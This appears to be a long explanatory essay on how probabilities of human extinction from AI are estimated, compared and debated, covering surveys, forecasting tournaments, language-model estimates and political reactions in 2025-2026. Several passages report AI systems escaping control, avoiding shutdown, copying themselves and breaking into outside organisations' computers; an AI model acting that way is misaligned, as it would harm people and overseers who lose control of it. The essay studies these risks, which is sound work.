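That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts received more than 170 million views within days, according to Klainerman. Coxon gave no probability, but L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that his colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%.

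The two statements soon became mixed up. Hubinger's ten years run until 2036, but a summary above the L.A. Times article says "this decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes him correctly but then describes his estimate as a 10% chance of destruction by 2030. A 10% risk over about four years instead of ten makes the risk in each year roughly two and a half times as high. Shendruk mainly objects that such a number sounds scientific although no data support it. The estimate is certainly a personal judgement and not a measurement, and the confusion over the date shows how easily people can repeat it without its conditions.

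Other estimates give no date. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade says the twelve are not representative, because it found them through its own contacts and safety staff are overrepresented.

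Some prominent people avoid giving a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, whose essay supplied two of the scenarios in the 2020 survey, now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". People might survive such a loss of control. In Scripps News's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares says he means literally everyone dying and considers it the most likely outcome. In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, replies that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove.

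Sceptics seldom publish a p(doom). Klainerman calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible, but he doesn't give a probability of his own. Researchers who think the idea is confused have little reason to put a number on it, and journalists have little reason to report that someone isn't worried. A list of famous people's estimates will therefore look more alarming than the opinions of the field. Such a list shows that some well-informed people take extinction very seriously, but the average of its estimates is almost meaningless.

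### An audience and 241 chatbots

A survey at Harvard University shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a talk there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments in the discussion that followed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

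The question was almost the same as the AI Impacts one. Before the talk, the median answer was already in the 40–60% range, about ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. People who attend an evening talk with that title are likely to be interested in the danger, and many probably came because they already believed in it. The comparison excludes about half of the 180 attendees because they did not complete both surveys.

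Kestin and Soares also asked the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This assumption can change an answer a great deal. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 50% if nobody intervenes and 10% if governments do, and sees a 40% chance that nobody intervenes. Her overall estimate is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10%, or 26%, but she would answer 50% on the Harvard form.

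After the event, the median rose to the 60–80% range. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Those who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most, with nine of the 15 raising them and none lowering them. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but ten people are too few to show how experts in general respond. The results are good evidence that a persuasive event can change newcomers' estimates, at least for that evening, but they don't show whether the new estimates are more accurate.

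In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The human researchers' answers to the same question in 2023 varied about five times as much.

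The models did not reach this apparent consensus independently. Developers train them on much of the same text, including published surveys and articles about p(doom). The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities in 18% of the explanations they gave with their answers. Developers also adjust how their models respond to sensitive questions. A model that answers 10% may just be repeating a typical human answer.

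A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a large sample. If there are n estimates and the errors in any two of them have a correlation of r, their average is only as informative as this number of independent estimates:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, 241 models are equivalent to about two independent estimates (241 ÷ 121). Even with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to fewer than ten. Nobody knows the real correlation, because calculating it would require knowing the right answer, but it is unlikely to be low when the models share so much training text.

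Kauk found one pattern that simple copying does not obviously explain. Models that cost more to use gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for a typical model at the cheapest end to about 13% at the most expensive. Expensive models are usually more capable, but their higher estimates may not reflect a better understanding of the risk. Newer models are usually more capable too, and they did not give higher estimates than older ones once Kauk had allowed for price and other differences. Expensive models might also just be better at recalling what worried experts have written.

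The models' answers varied least on the cause of a catastrophe. Given a choice of four causes, the models picked loss of control in 88% of answers and malicious use in almost none. The safety researchers in the 2020 survey had no such clear favourite, although they chose from a different list. People who ask a chatbot about these risks may therefore think that experts agree much more than they do.

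### Which estimates can be compared?

The table separates three kinds of outcome. The middle column combines extinction with permanent disempowerment because AI Impacts asked about them together, and none of these studies gives a figure for disempowerment alone. Survey figures are medians unless the table says otherwise, and a dash means there is no estimate here for that outcome.

| Who and when | Horizon and conditions | Extinction | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Catastrophe |
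|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT experts, 2022, all causes | By 2100 | 6% | – | 20% (at least 10% of humanity dies) |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022, all causes | By 2100 | 1% | – | 9% (same threshold) |
| XPT experts, 2022, AI only | By 2100 | 3% | – | – |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022, AI only | By 2100 | 0.38% | – | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 | No date | – | 5% (middle 90%: 0–70%) | – |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | No date | – | 10% (middle half: 1–25%) | – |
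| MIT panel, late 2025 | By late 2030, no new precautions | – | – | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks (mean; over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or similar) |
| Harvard audience after the talk, March 2026 | No date, companies largely unimpeded | – | 60–80% | – |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | No date | – | 10% (middle 90%: 3.5–15.8%) | – |
| Hinton, December 2024 | 30 years | 10–20% | – | – |
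| Hubinger, September 2026 | 10 years | Over 10% | – | – |
| Nanda, 2026 | None given | At least 10% | – | – |
| Irving, 2026 | None given | About 50% | – | – |

The most reliable comparison is between the experts and superforecasters in the XPT rows, who answered the same questions in the same months, as long as AI figures are compared with AI figures and all-cause figures with all-cause figures. The two surveys of AI researchers are also comparable, since AI Impacts used the same question in both and drew respondents from similar lists. The language models answered that question too, so their figure can be compared with the researchers', but it doesn't count as an independent opinion. The Harvard figure needs more caution because of the added condition and the audience.

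Hinton and Hubinger both estimate the risk of extinction, so their figures can be compared after adjusting for the different time periods. If the risk in Hubinger's first decade were exactly 10% and stayed the same in each of the next two, the total over 30 years would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. That is above Hinton's range, but the two would agree if Hubinger expected most of the danger to come in the first decade. Nanda's and Irving's estimates can't be adjusted this way because they gave no date.

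The 5% from AI researchers in 2023 and the superforecasters' 0.38% are often compared, but the 5% includes disempowerment and has no deadline. It would therefore be higher even if both groups held identical views about extinction by 2100, provided they thought disempowerment or extinction after 2100 at all likely. The MIT panel's 21.5% can't be compared with any other row, because an AI-assisted cyberattack that cost banks $150 billion in 2029 would count towards that figure but not the others.

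## Can probabilities for an unprecedented event be trusted?

Probabilities of an AI catastrophe are too uncertain to treat as measurements, but they can still show what people believe and where they disagree. Anyone can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains on the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Forecasts of human extinction have no such track record, because extinction has never happened and nobody would survive to check them.

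Humanity's survival wouldn't settle which estimates to trust either. The XPT's superforecasters in effect gave humanity a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction through AI by 2100, and the experts gave it 97%, so survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' estimate by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1. For now, the best anyone can do is examine how people arrive at these numbers and test the same people on questions whose answers can be checked.

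### How do researchers arrive at a number?

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and finds that every source on AI relied at least partly on opinion. Other sciences also use expert opinion when data are scarce, so the estimates aren't worthless, but some ways of collecting opinions are much better than others.

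The simplest method is to calculate a **base rate** by dividing the number of times something has happened by the number of years observed. This works fairly well for asteroids, but no AI has ever caused a catastrophe on this scale, so there are no past events to count.

Near misses can help estimate a risk when the record is short. If an asteroid strike has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, there is about a 67% chance that a given century will pass without one, and such a century could make the danger look smaller than it is. Counting the asteroids that narrowly missed the Earth would give a better estimate. The AI agents that broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026 might count as near misses for AI, but nobody knows how many such incidents to expect for each catastrophe, or whether such incidents would ever lead to one.

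Researchers can disagree enormously even when they have some data. Beard and colleagues describe two teams that estimated the risk of laboratory research on influenza starting a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape control, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

**Large models** simulate how a system behaves. Climate scientists can adapt theirs to study extreme warming, and epidemiologists can do the same for a severe pandemic. No comparable model exists for an AI takeover. Such a model would have to represent how AI systems gain power and how companies, governments and armies respond, and researchers don't have well-tested equations for either.

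**Decomposition** breaks a disaster into steps that are easier to judge. Carlsmith's six premises are a simple example. Engineers often use a more flexible version called a fault tree, which shows the combinations of failures that would bring down a system. Suppose an AI could escape control in two ways, with independent chances of 10% and 5%. The chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. If people then have a 20% chance of failing to shut the AI down, the chance of disaster is 2.9%.

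This calculation assumes that an escape doesn't affect whether the shutdown works. But a company careless enough to let an AI escape might also be bad at shutting it down. If an escape raises the chance of a failed shutdown to 60%, the chance of disaster is 8.7%, three times as high. A Bayesian network, a diagram that records such connections with a probability for each, handles them better than a fault tree. But someone has to supply the probabilities, and when evidence is scarce the result depends heavily on the first guesses.

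**Expert elicitation** means asking people who know the subject. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few people who publish estimates of existential risk report having had any. Surveys can cancel out individual errors, but not errors that respondents share. The Delphi method, which the MIT panel used, adds several rounds of exchange between experts.

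The way an interviewer questions experts can affect their answers as much as the choice of experts. The researcher David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and several disputed that it could ever happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, then had them work out what properties such a disease would need. Afterwards only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it in time. Manheim had persuaded the others to take the question seriously, but pushing experts towards a scenario may also make it seem more likely to them.

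**Forecasting tournaments** reward people for accurate predictions. Researchers used them to identify superforecasters, but even superforecasters were markedly less accurate on questions more than a year ahead. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and it's hard to find near-term events that reliably indicate long-term outcomes. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, have a further problem because nobody can collect their winnings after extinction.

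The table gives Beard and colleagues' ratings of how well each method uses the available evidence ("rigour") and deals with uncertainty. They describe these ratings as informal.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates and simple models | Low | Low | No past catastrophes to count |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Steps may depend on each other |
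| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Many of the probabilities would be guesses |
| Adapted large models | High | High | No suitable model exists |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | Bias and overconfidence |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Respondents may share the same errors |
| Forecasts weighted by track record | Low to medium | Low | Skill at short-run questions may not carry over |
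| Delphi and similar methods | High to medium | Medium | Depends on who is on the panel |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | No payout after extinction |

The best-rated methods are the hardest to apply to AI, so most published estimates come from individual opinions and surveys. Beard and colleagues recommend more structured methods such as Delphi, which would make the reasoning easier to examine but can't supply evidence the experts don't have.

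### What if the argument itself is wrong?

Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of disaster *if the report's argument is sound*. The chance that its authors made a serious mistake is probably far greater than 1 in a billion. The full calculation has to include both possibilities:

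P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total is:

10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6

That is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that probability comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument, so checking the argument would be much more useful than refining the 1 in a billion estimate.

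Serious mistakes are common enough for this to matter. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal came under as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose of a medicine wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill.

Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into errors of theory, model and calculation. In the 19th century the physicist Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million. They understood the physics but had left an important reaction out of their model. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 to a calculation error,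 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

One example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. A safety study for a collider in New York put the risk of one type of disaster below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. It did contain a flaw, which nobody noticed until the collider had run for five years. The study relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would be here to observe it. When Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this, they put the risk even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion per year, which supported the study's reassuring conclusion despite its flawed argument.

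*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40, far smaller than 1 in a trillion. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence by itself.

A second, independent argument can reduce the problem. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. With the same figures as before, the total risk falls from about 1 in a million to about 2 in a billion. The study that Mangano co-wrote used several arguments in this way. It argued that tiny black holes would quickly decay. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and natural collisions would already have made similar ones. If that argument failed too, dense stars that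 have survived such collisions set a limit on how dangerous the black holes could be.

The weak point in the formula is the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. Someone who thinks that risk would still be 1 in a billion can leave the total at 1 in a billion. Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but *not* dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two risks cancel out.

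The formula is a particular problem for people with extreme views on AI. A sceptic might accept an argument that the risk is 1 in a million. If she allows a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, and thinks the risk would then be 2%, her total is about 0.1%, a thousand times higher. Someone else might accept an argument that superintelligence would be 99% likely to kill everyone. If he allows a 20% chance that the argument is wrong, and thinks the risk would then be 10%, his total falls to about 81%.

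Both can keep their original figures only if they are almost certain that their reasoning is right. Such certainty is hard to justify for AI, where people disagree about the theory itself, such as whether capable systems will tend to seek power. Independent arguments are also hard to find. Ten essays that all assume machines will pursue unwanted goals amount to not much more than one argument.

### How the question changes the answer

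People can give very different numbers when asked for the same judgement in different ways. The gap between answers to AI Impacts' questions about tasks and occupations was 56 years in 2024, and Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than 60 years in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But the questions also differed in other ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider specific jobs such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of practical difficulties.

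The forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues asked half of the 2023 respondents for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and the typical answer was 17 years away. They asked the other half for the chance that this would happen within a set number of years, such as 10 or 20. Those answers implied that the 50% point was 34 years away, twice as far. AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

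The estimates of catastrophe also varied with the question. When respondents had to divide 100% among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, they gave an average of 9% to extremely bad ones, "e.g. human extinction". When AI Impacts asked directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment, the averages were between 14% and 19%. Extremely bad outcomes should be at least as likely as extinction, since they include it. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have lowered the first estimate, or being asked directly about extinction may have raised the second.

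These effects are small compared with the roughly millionfold drop in estimates that the Forecasting Research Institute found when it changed how it asked the public about extinction. It first asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% for all causes and 2% for AI. In a follow-up, it asked members of the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X" and gave them examples of unlikely events, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). The median answers fell to 1 in 15 million for all causes and 1 in 30 million for AI.

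| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for odds, with examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

The low answers may not reflect people's beliefs any better than the high ones. Someone who thinks extinction is "very unlikely" may write 1% when asked for a percentage, because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero. After seeing the examples about lightning and presidents, the same person may write 1 in 10 million. The percentage format could raise answers, but the examples could also lower them. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its experiment can't show how much each contributed. A better test would give some people percentages with very rare examples, and others odds with common ones, such as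 rolling a six.

Most of the public had probably never thought about these numbers. Grace and colleagues suggest that their AI researchers would be less easily influenced, partly because those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. They still conclude that such large effects from unimportant changes are evidence that any single answer is inaccurate.

### How wide is the disagreement?

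A median can hide how much a group disagrees. Among the XPT's superforecasters, the highest answer for extinction through AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Most of the AI experts' answers fell between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. For extinction by 2030, the experts' answers differed by a factor of up to about ten billion.

When answers differ this much, the result can depend largely on which average is used. Suppose five people put the risk at 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.4%, 5% and 50%. The median is 0.4%, while the ordinary mean is about 11%, nearly all of it due to the one person who answered 50%. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five answers multiplied together, is 0.16%. A newspaper could report any of the three as the group's view, although the highest is about 70 times the lowest.

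A wide spread of estimates can overstate how much people disagree in practice. Someone who says 1 in a billion and someone who says 1 in a million differ by a factor of 1,000, but they would probably agree about almost every decision. The difference between 0.1% and 10% is a factor of 100 and matters far more. The most extreme answers near zero may also be different ways of writing "practically impossible".

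### What the forecasters got right and wrong

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute released *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which checks the 38 of the 172 XPT questions that had answers by then. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. If one group had been much better at predicting the near future, that would have been some reason to trust its view of the distant future.

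Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Experts had given that result an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. The other three AI results were scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and comprehension of long texts.

| AI result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
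|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Mathematics test (MATH) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Reading test (QuALITY) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The olympiad result favours the experts' view of AI progress by nearly 4 to 1, since 8.6 is almost four times 2.3. Together, the four results would favour it by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they all depend on the same improvement in language models, so the evidence is a good deal weaker than that. It still suggests that superforecasters understood the speed of AI progress less well than the experts did.

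The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Forecasters can evidently be too cautious about one technology and too hopeful about another.

Members of the public did much worse than superforecasters and experts, but the typical member of either group still failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Such rules do well on rare events that don't happen and things that change slowly, which many of the questions were about. The "no change" rule would also predict no extinction every year until extinction happened, so we can learn very little about unprecedented events from its success.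 The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no connection between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their worry about extinction and other long-run risks. The best forecasters have therefore not shown that the risk is low. The olympiad result doesn't prove the worried experts right about extinction either, because solving mathematics problems faster than expected doesn't show whether a system will turn on people or whether people can stop it.

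More of the XPT's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists, roughly an AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The answer will further test how well each group understands AI progress, but it will only indirectly test their views on extinction.

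Four months of discussion in the XPT changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this is because people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when any embarrassing result is far off. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. Both findings fit this explanation, but unbiased participants could produce the same pattern of forecasts. Someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI in 2060 should give a low number for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

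### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The institute next tried to find out exactly what the two sides disagreed about. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe unlikely and 11 who were very concerned about one (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group were all experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Since the institute chose people for their strong disagreement, the gap between them doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

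Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. These small changes were only partly due to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they had done so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

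The definition of catastrophe covered only extinction and a collapse in which the population stayed below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. It excluded a future in which people live comfortably under permanent machine rule, so someone very worried about gradual disempowerment could have given a low probability.

The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, even the answer to this question would close only about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap, or around 5%.

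Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, give figures that help explain why. The sceptics thought there was about a 1% chance of such a finding. It would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to about 1%, still far below the concerned group's estimate. If it didn't happen, their estimate would hardly change, because they already thought it unlikely.

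The two groups also wanted to know different things, so answers to one group's questions would often not change the other's views. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the intended goals. Another was about a war between major powers, which might lead governments to rush AI development. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real examples of harmful power-seeking.

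The speed of AI progress accounted for little of the disagreement. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also thought that dangerous goals would be less common in AI, that killing everyone would be harder, and that society would respond better than the concerned group expected.

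Over a thousand years, the two groups' estimates were close. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the world's population or make people's lives very unhappy. The sceptics' figure shows that many of them expected serious trouble from AI eventually, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The question included outcomes less severe than extinction, so the groups may still have disagreed about extinction.

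Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to general views of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals when humans arrived on new continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a long theoretical argument. Both starting points are reasonable, and the two groups could not establish in two months of debate which was the better guide to AI.

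Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which is strong evidence that misunderstanding was not the only reason they disagreed. The results are weaker evidence that no fact could bring the two sides together, because the participants had only weeks to think of cruxes and had to guess how they would react to future events. People sometimes change their minds more after seeing something happen than they predicted they would.

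### Should people stop giving numbers?

The case for dropping these probabilities is serious. Nobody can test them, they make guesses sound scientific, and a change of wording shifted the public's estimate of the risk from AI by a factor of 600,000. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such estimates are too uncertain and too poorly supported by evidence to act on. Refusing to give a number may be the honest response for someone who has no idea whether the risk is 1 in a million or 1 in 10.

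Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, replied in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris that people rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. A politician who wants new laws to prevent an AI catastrophe must think the risk is high enough to matter, and one who opposes them may think it is negligible. If they publish their numbers, others can ask what assumptions are behind them. He compared this with inflation forecasts, which economists have collected since the 1960s, partly so that people can see how expectations change. The comparison is limited because economists can soon check their forecasts against actual inflation.

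Karger concedes that researchers don't yet know how to get reliable estimates of very unlikely events from people, and that the XPT's figures could be too high or too low. He also sees why a government might prefer an analyst's explanation to an unexplained number from a group of strangers.

Rough numbers are most useful for finding out which decisions depend on them. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk from AI by a tenth, and treat every AI catastrophe as killing all 8 billion people. The rule's value then depends on the starting risk:

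| Starting risk | Who gave it | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Concerned group, 2023 | 160 million |
| 0.12% | Sceptics, 2023 | 960,000 |
| 1 in 30 million | Public, asked for odds | About 27 |

The first two figures differ by a factor of more than 160, but both groups could support the rule if it imposed little burden. They might disagree about a ban on advanced AI, which would also deprive people of any benefits the technology brings. Someone who accepted the third figure would have little reason to support either measure. All three could agree that "AI might be dangerous", so that statement would not show how far apart their estimates are or which measures they would support.

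This is a good reason to keep the numbers, but not to report them as most people do now. Beard and colleagues recommend following the UN's climate panel, which states separately how likely something is and how confident its scientists are in that judgement. They think researchers often leave out their doubts and reasoning for fear of looking less credible. A more useful forecast might be "between 0.1% and 10% by 2100, with low confidence, mainly because I can't judge how well governments would respond". Unlike "5%" alone, this would show readers what the forecaster doesn't know and what evidence ought to change the estimate.

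## How seriously do governments, companies and the public take the risk?

The heads of leading AI companies and some senior politicians now talk openly about AI causing human extinction. But companies and governments have mostly acted on smaller dangers, such as AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers. Most people tell pollsters they worry that AI could end humanity, but they rank nuclear war and climate change above it, and very few name AI as one of their most important political issues.

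### From a one-sentence warning to calls for a slowdown

The best-known warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories wanted the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatures on the day of its release. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the release, notes that executives from Microsoft and Google signed but Meta's did not.

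The signatories included people who had spent their careers on the other hazards, such as the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations. They had little to gain from promoting a rival cause, so their signatures are better evidence of real concern than those of people who sell AI.

However, the sentence was easy to sign because it gave no probability, date or cause of extinction, and did not claim that AI was as dangerous as nuclear war. People who put the risk at 1% or at 90% could both have signed it. The Center for AI Safety kept it short because it wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts shared the worry. Worried researchers may keep quiet if they think their colleagues would find the idea absurd, and a public list of names removes that reason. The list shows that many well-informed people take the risk seriously, but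 not how large they think it is.

The statement also contained no specific demands. Two months earlier, Elon Musk and many others had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a more specific call to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

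In 2026 much of the pressure came from inside the companies. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* reports that at the end of July more than 1,200 employees of large American AI companies signed a letter asking for international coordination and slower development of the most advanced systems. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Within days Dario Amodei, the company's head, called for the whole industry to slow down, and Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him. Amodei and Altman had both signed the 2023 statement, but now they were asking for limits on their own industry.

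Coxon warned about extinction, but Amodei also gave less extreme reasons. Kommersant's *63% американцев верят в вероятность ИИ-апокалипсиса* reports that he feared AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He thought a swarm of rogue models might, within 6 to 12 months, take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The MIT panel would have counted that as a catastrophe, but people could recover from it.

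Politicians were divided. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that if the people developing the technology were clear about the danger, politicians should be too. In the US Senate, Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). On 14 September he called the risk of extinction from AI a hoax.

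### What official assessments cover

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the law behind RAND's study of six hazards, Congress defined existential risk as the potential for human extinction. This definition leaves out permanent disempowerment and unrecoverable collapse, though the law's other main term, "global catastrophic risk", covers serious harm to civilisation. The law lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change. It does not name AI, but includes threats from "emerging technologies".

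Britain's National Risk Register of 2023 plots hazards such as pandemics on a chart of likelihood against impact. It leaves AI off the chart and classes it alongside climate change as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually weakens society. Its examples of the harm AI might do are misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness. The chart covers only the next two to five years, so it would not suit a danger that might grow over decades, however seriously officials took it.

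The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives much more attention to loss of control, though it found that today's systems could not cause it. Governments do not have to follow the report's advice.

None of these documents gives an official probability of extinction through AI. Officials may have no number they would be willing to defend, so the omission doesn't show that they think the risk is negligible. But the risk is harder to plan for without one. An emergency planner can weigh the cost of a vaccine stockpile against the chance of a pandemic, but has no comparable probability for AI.

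### What would acting on a 10% risk look like?

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed a detailed agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

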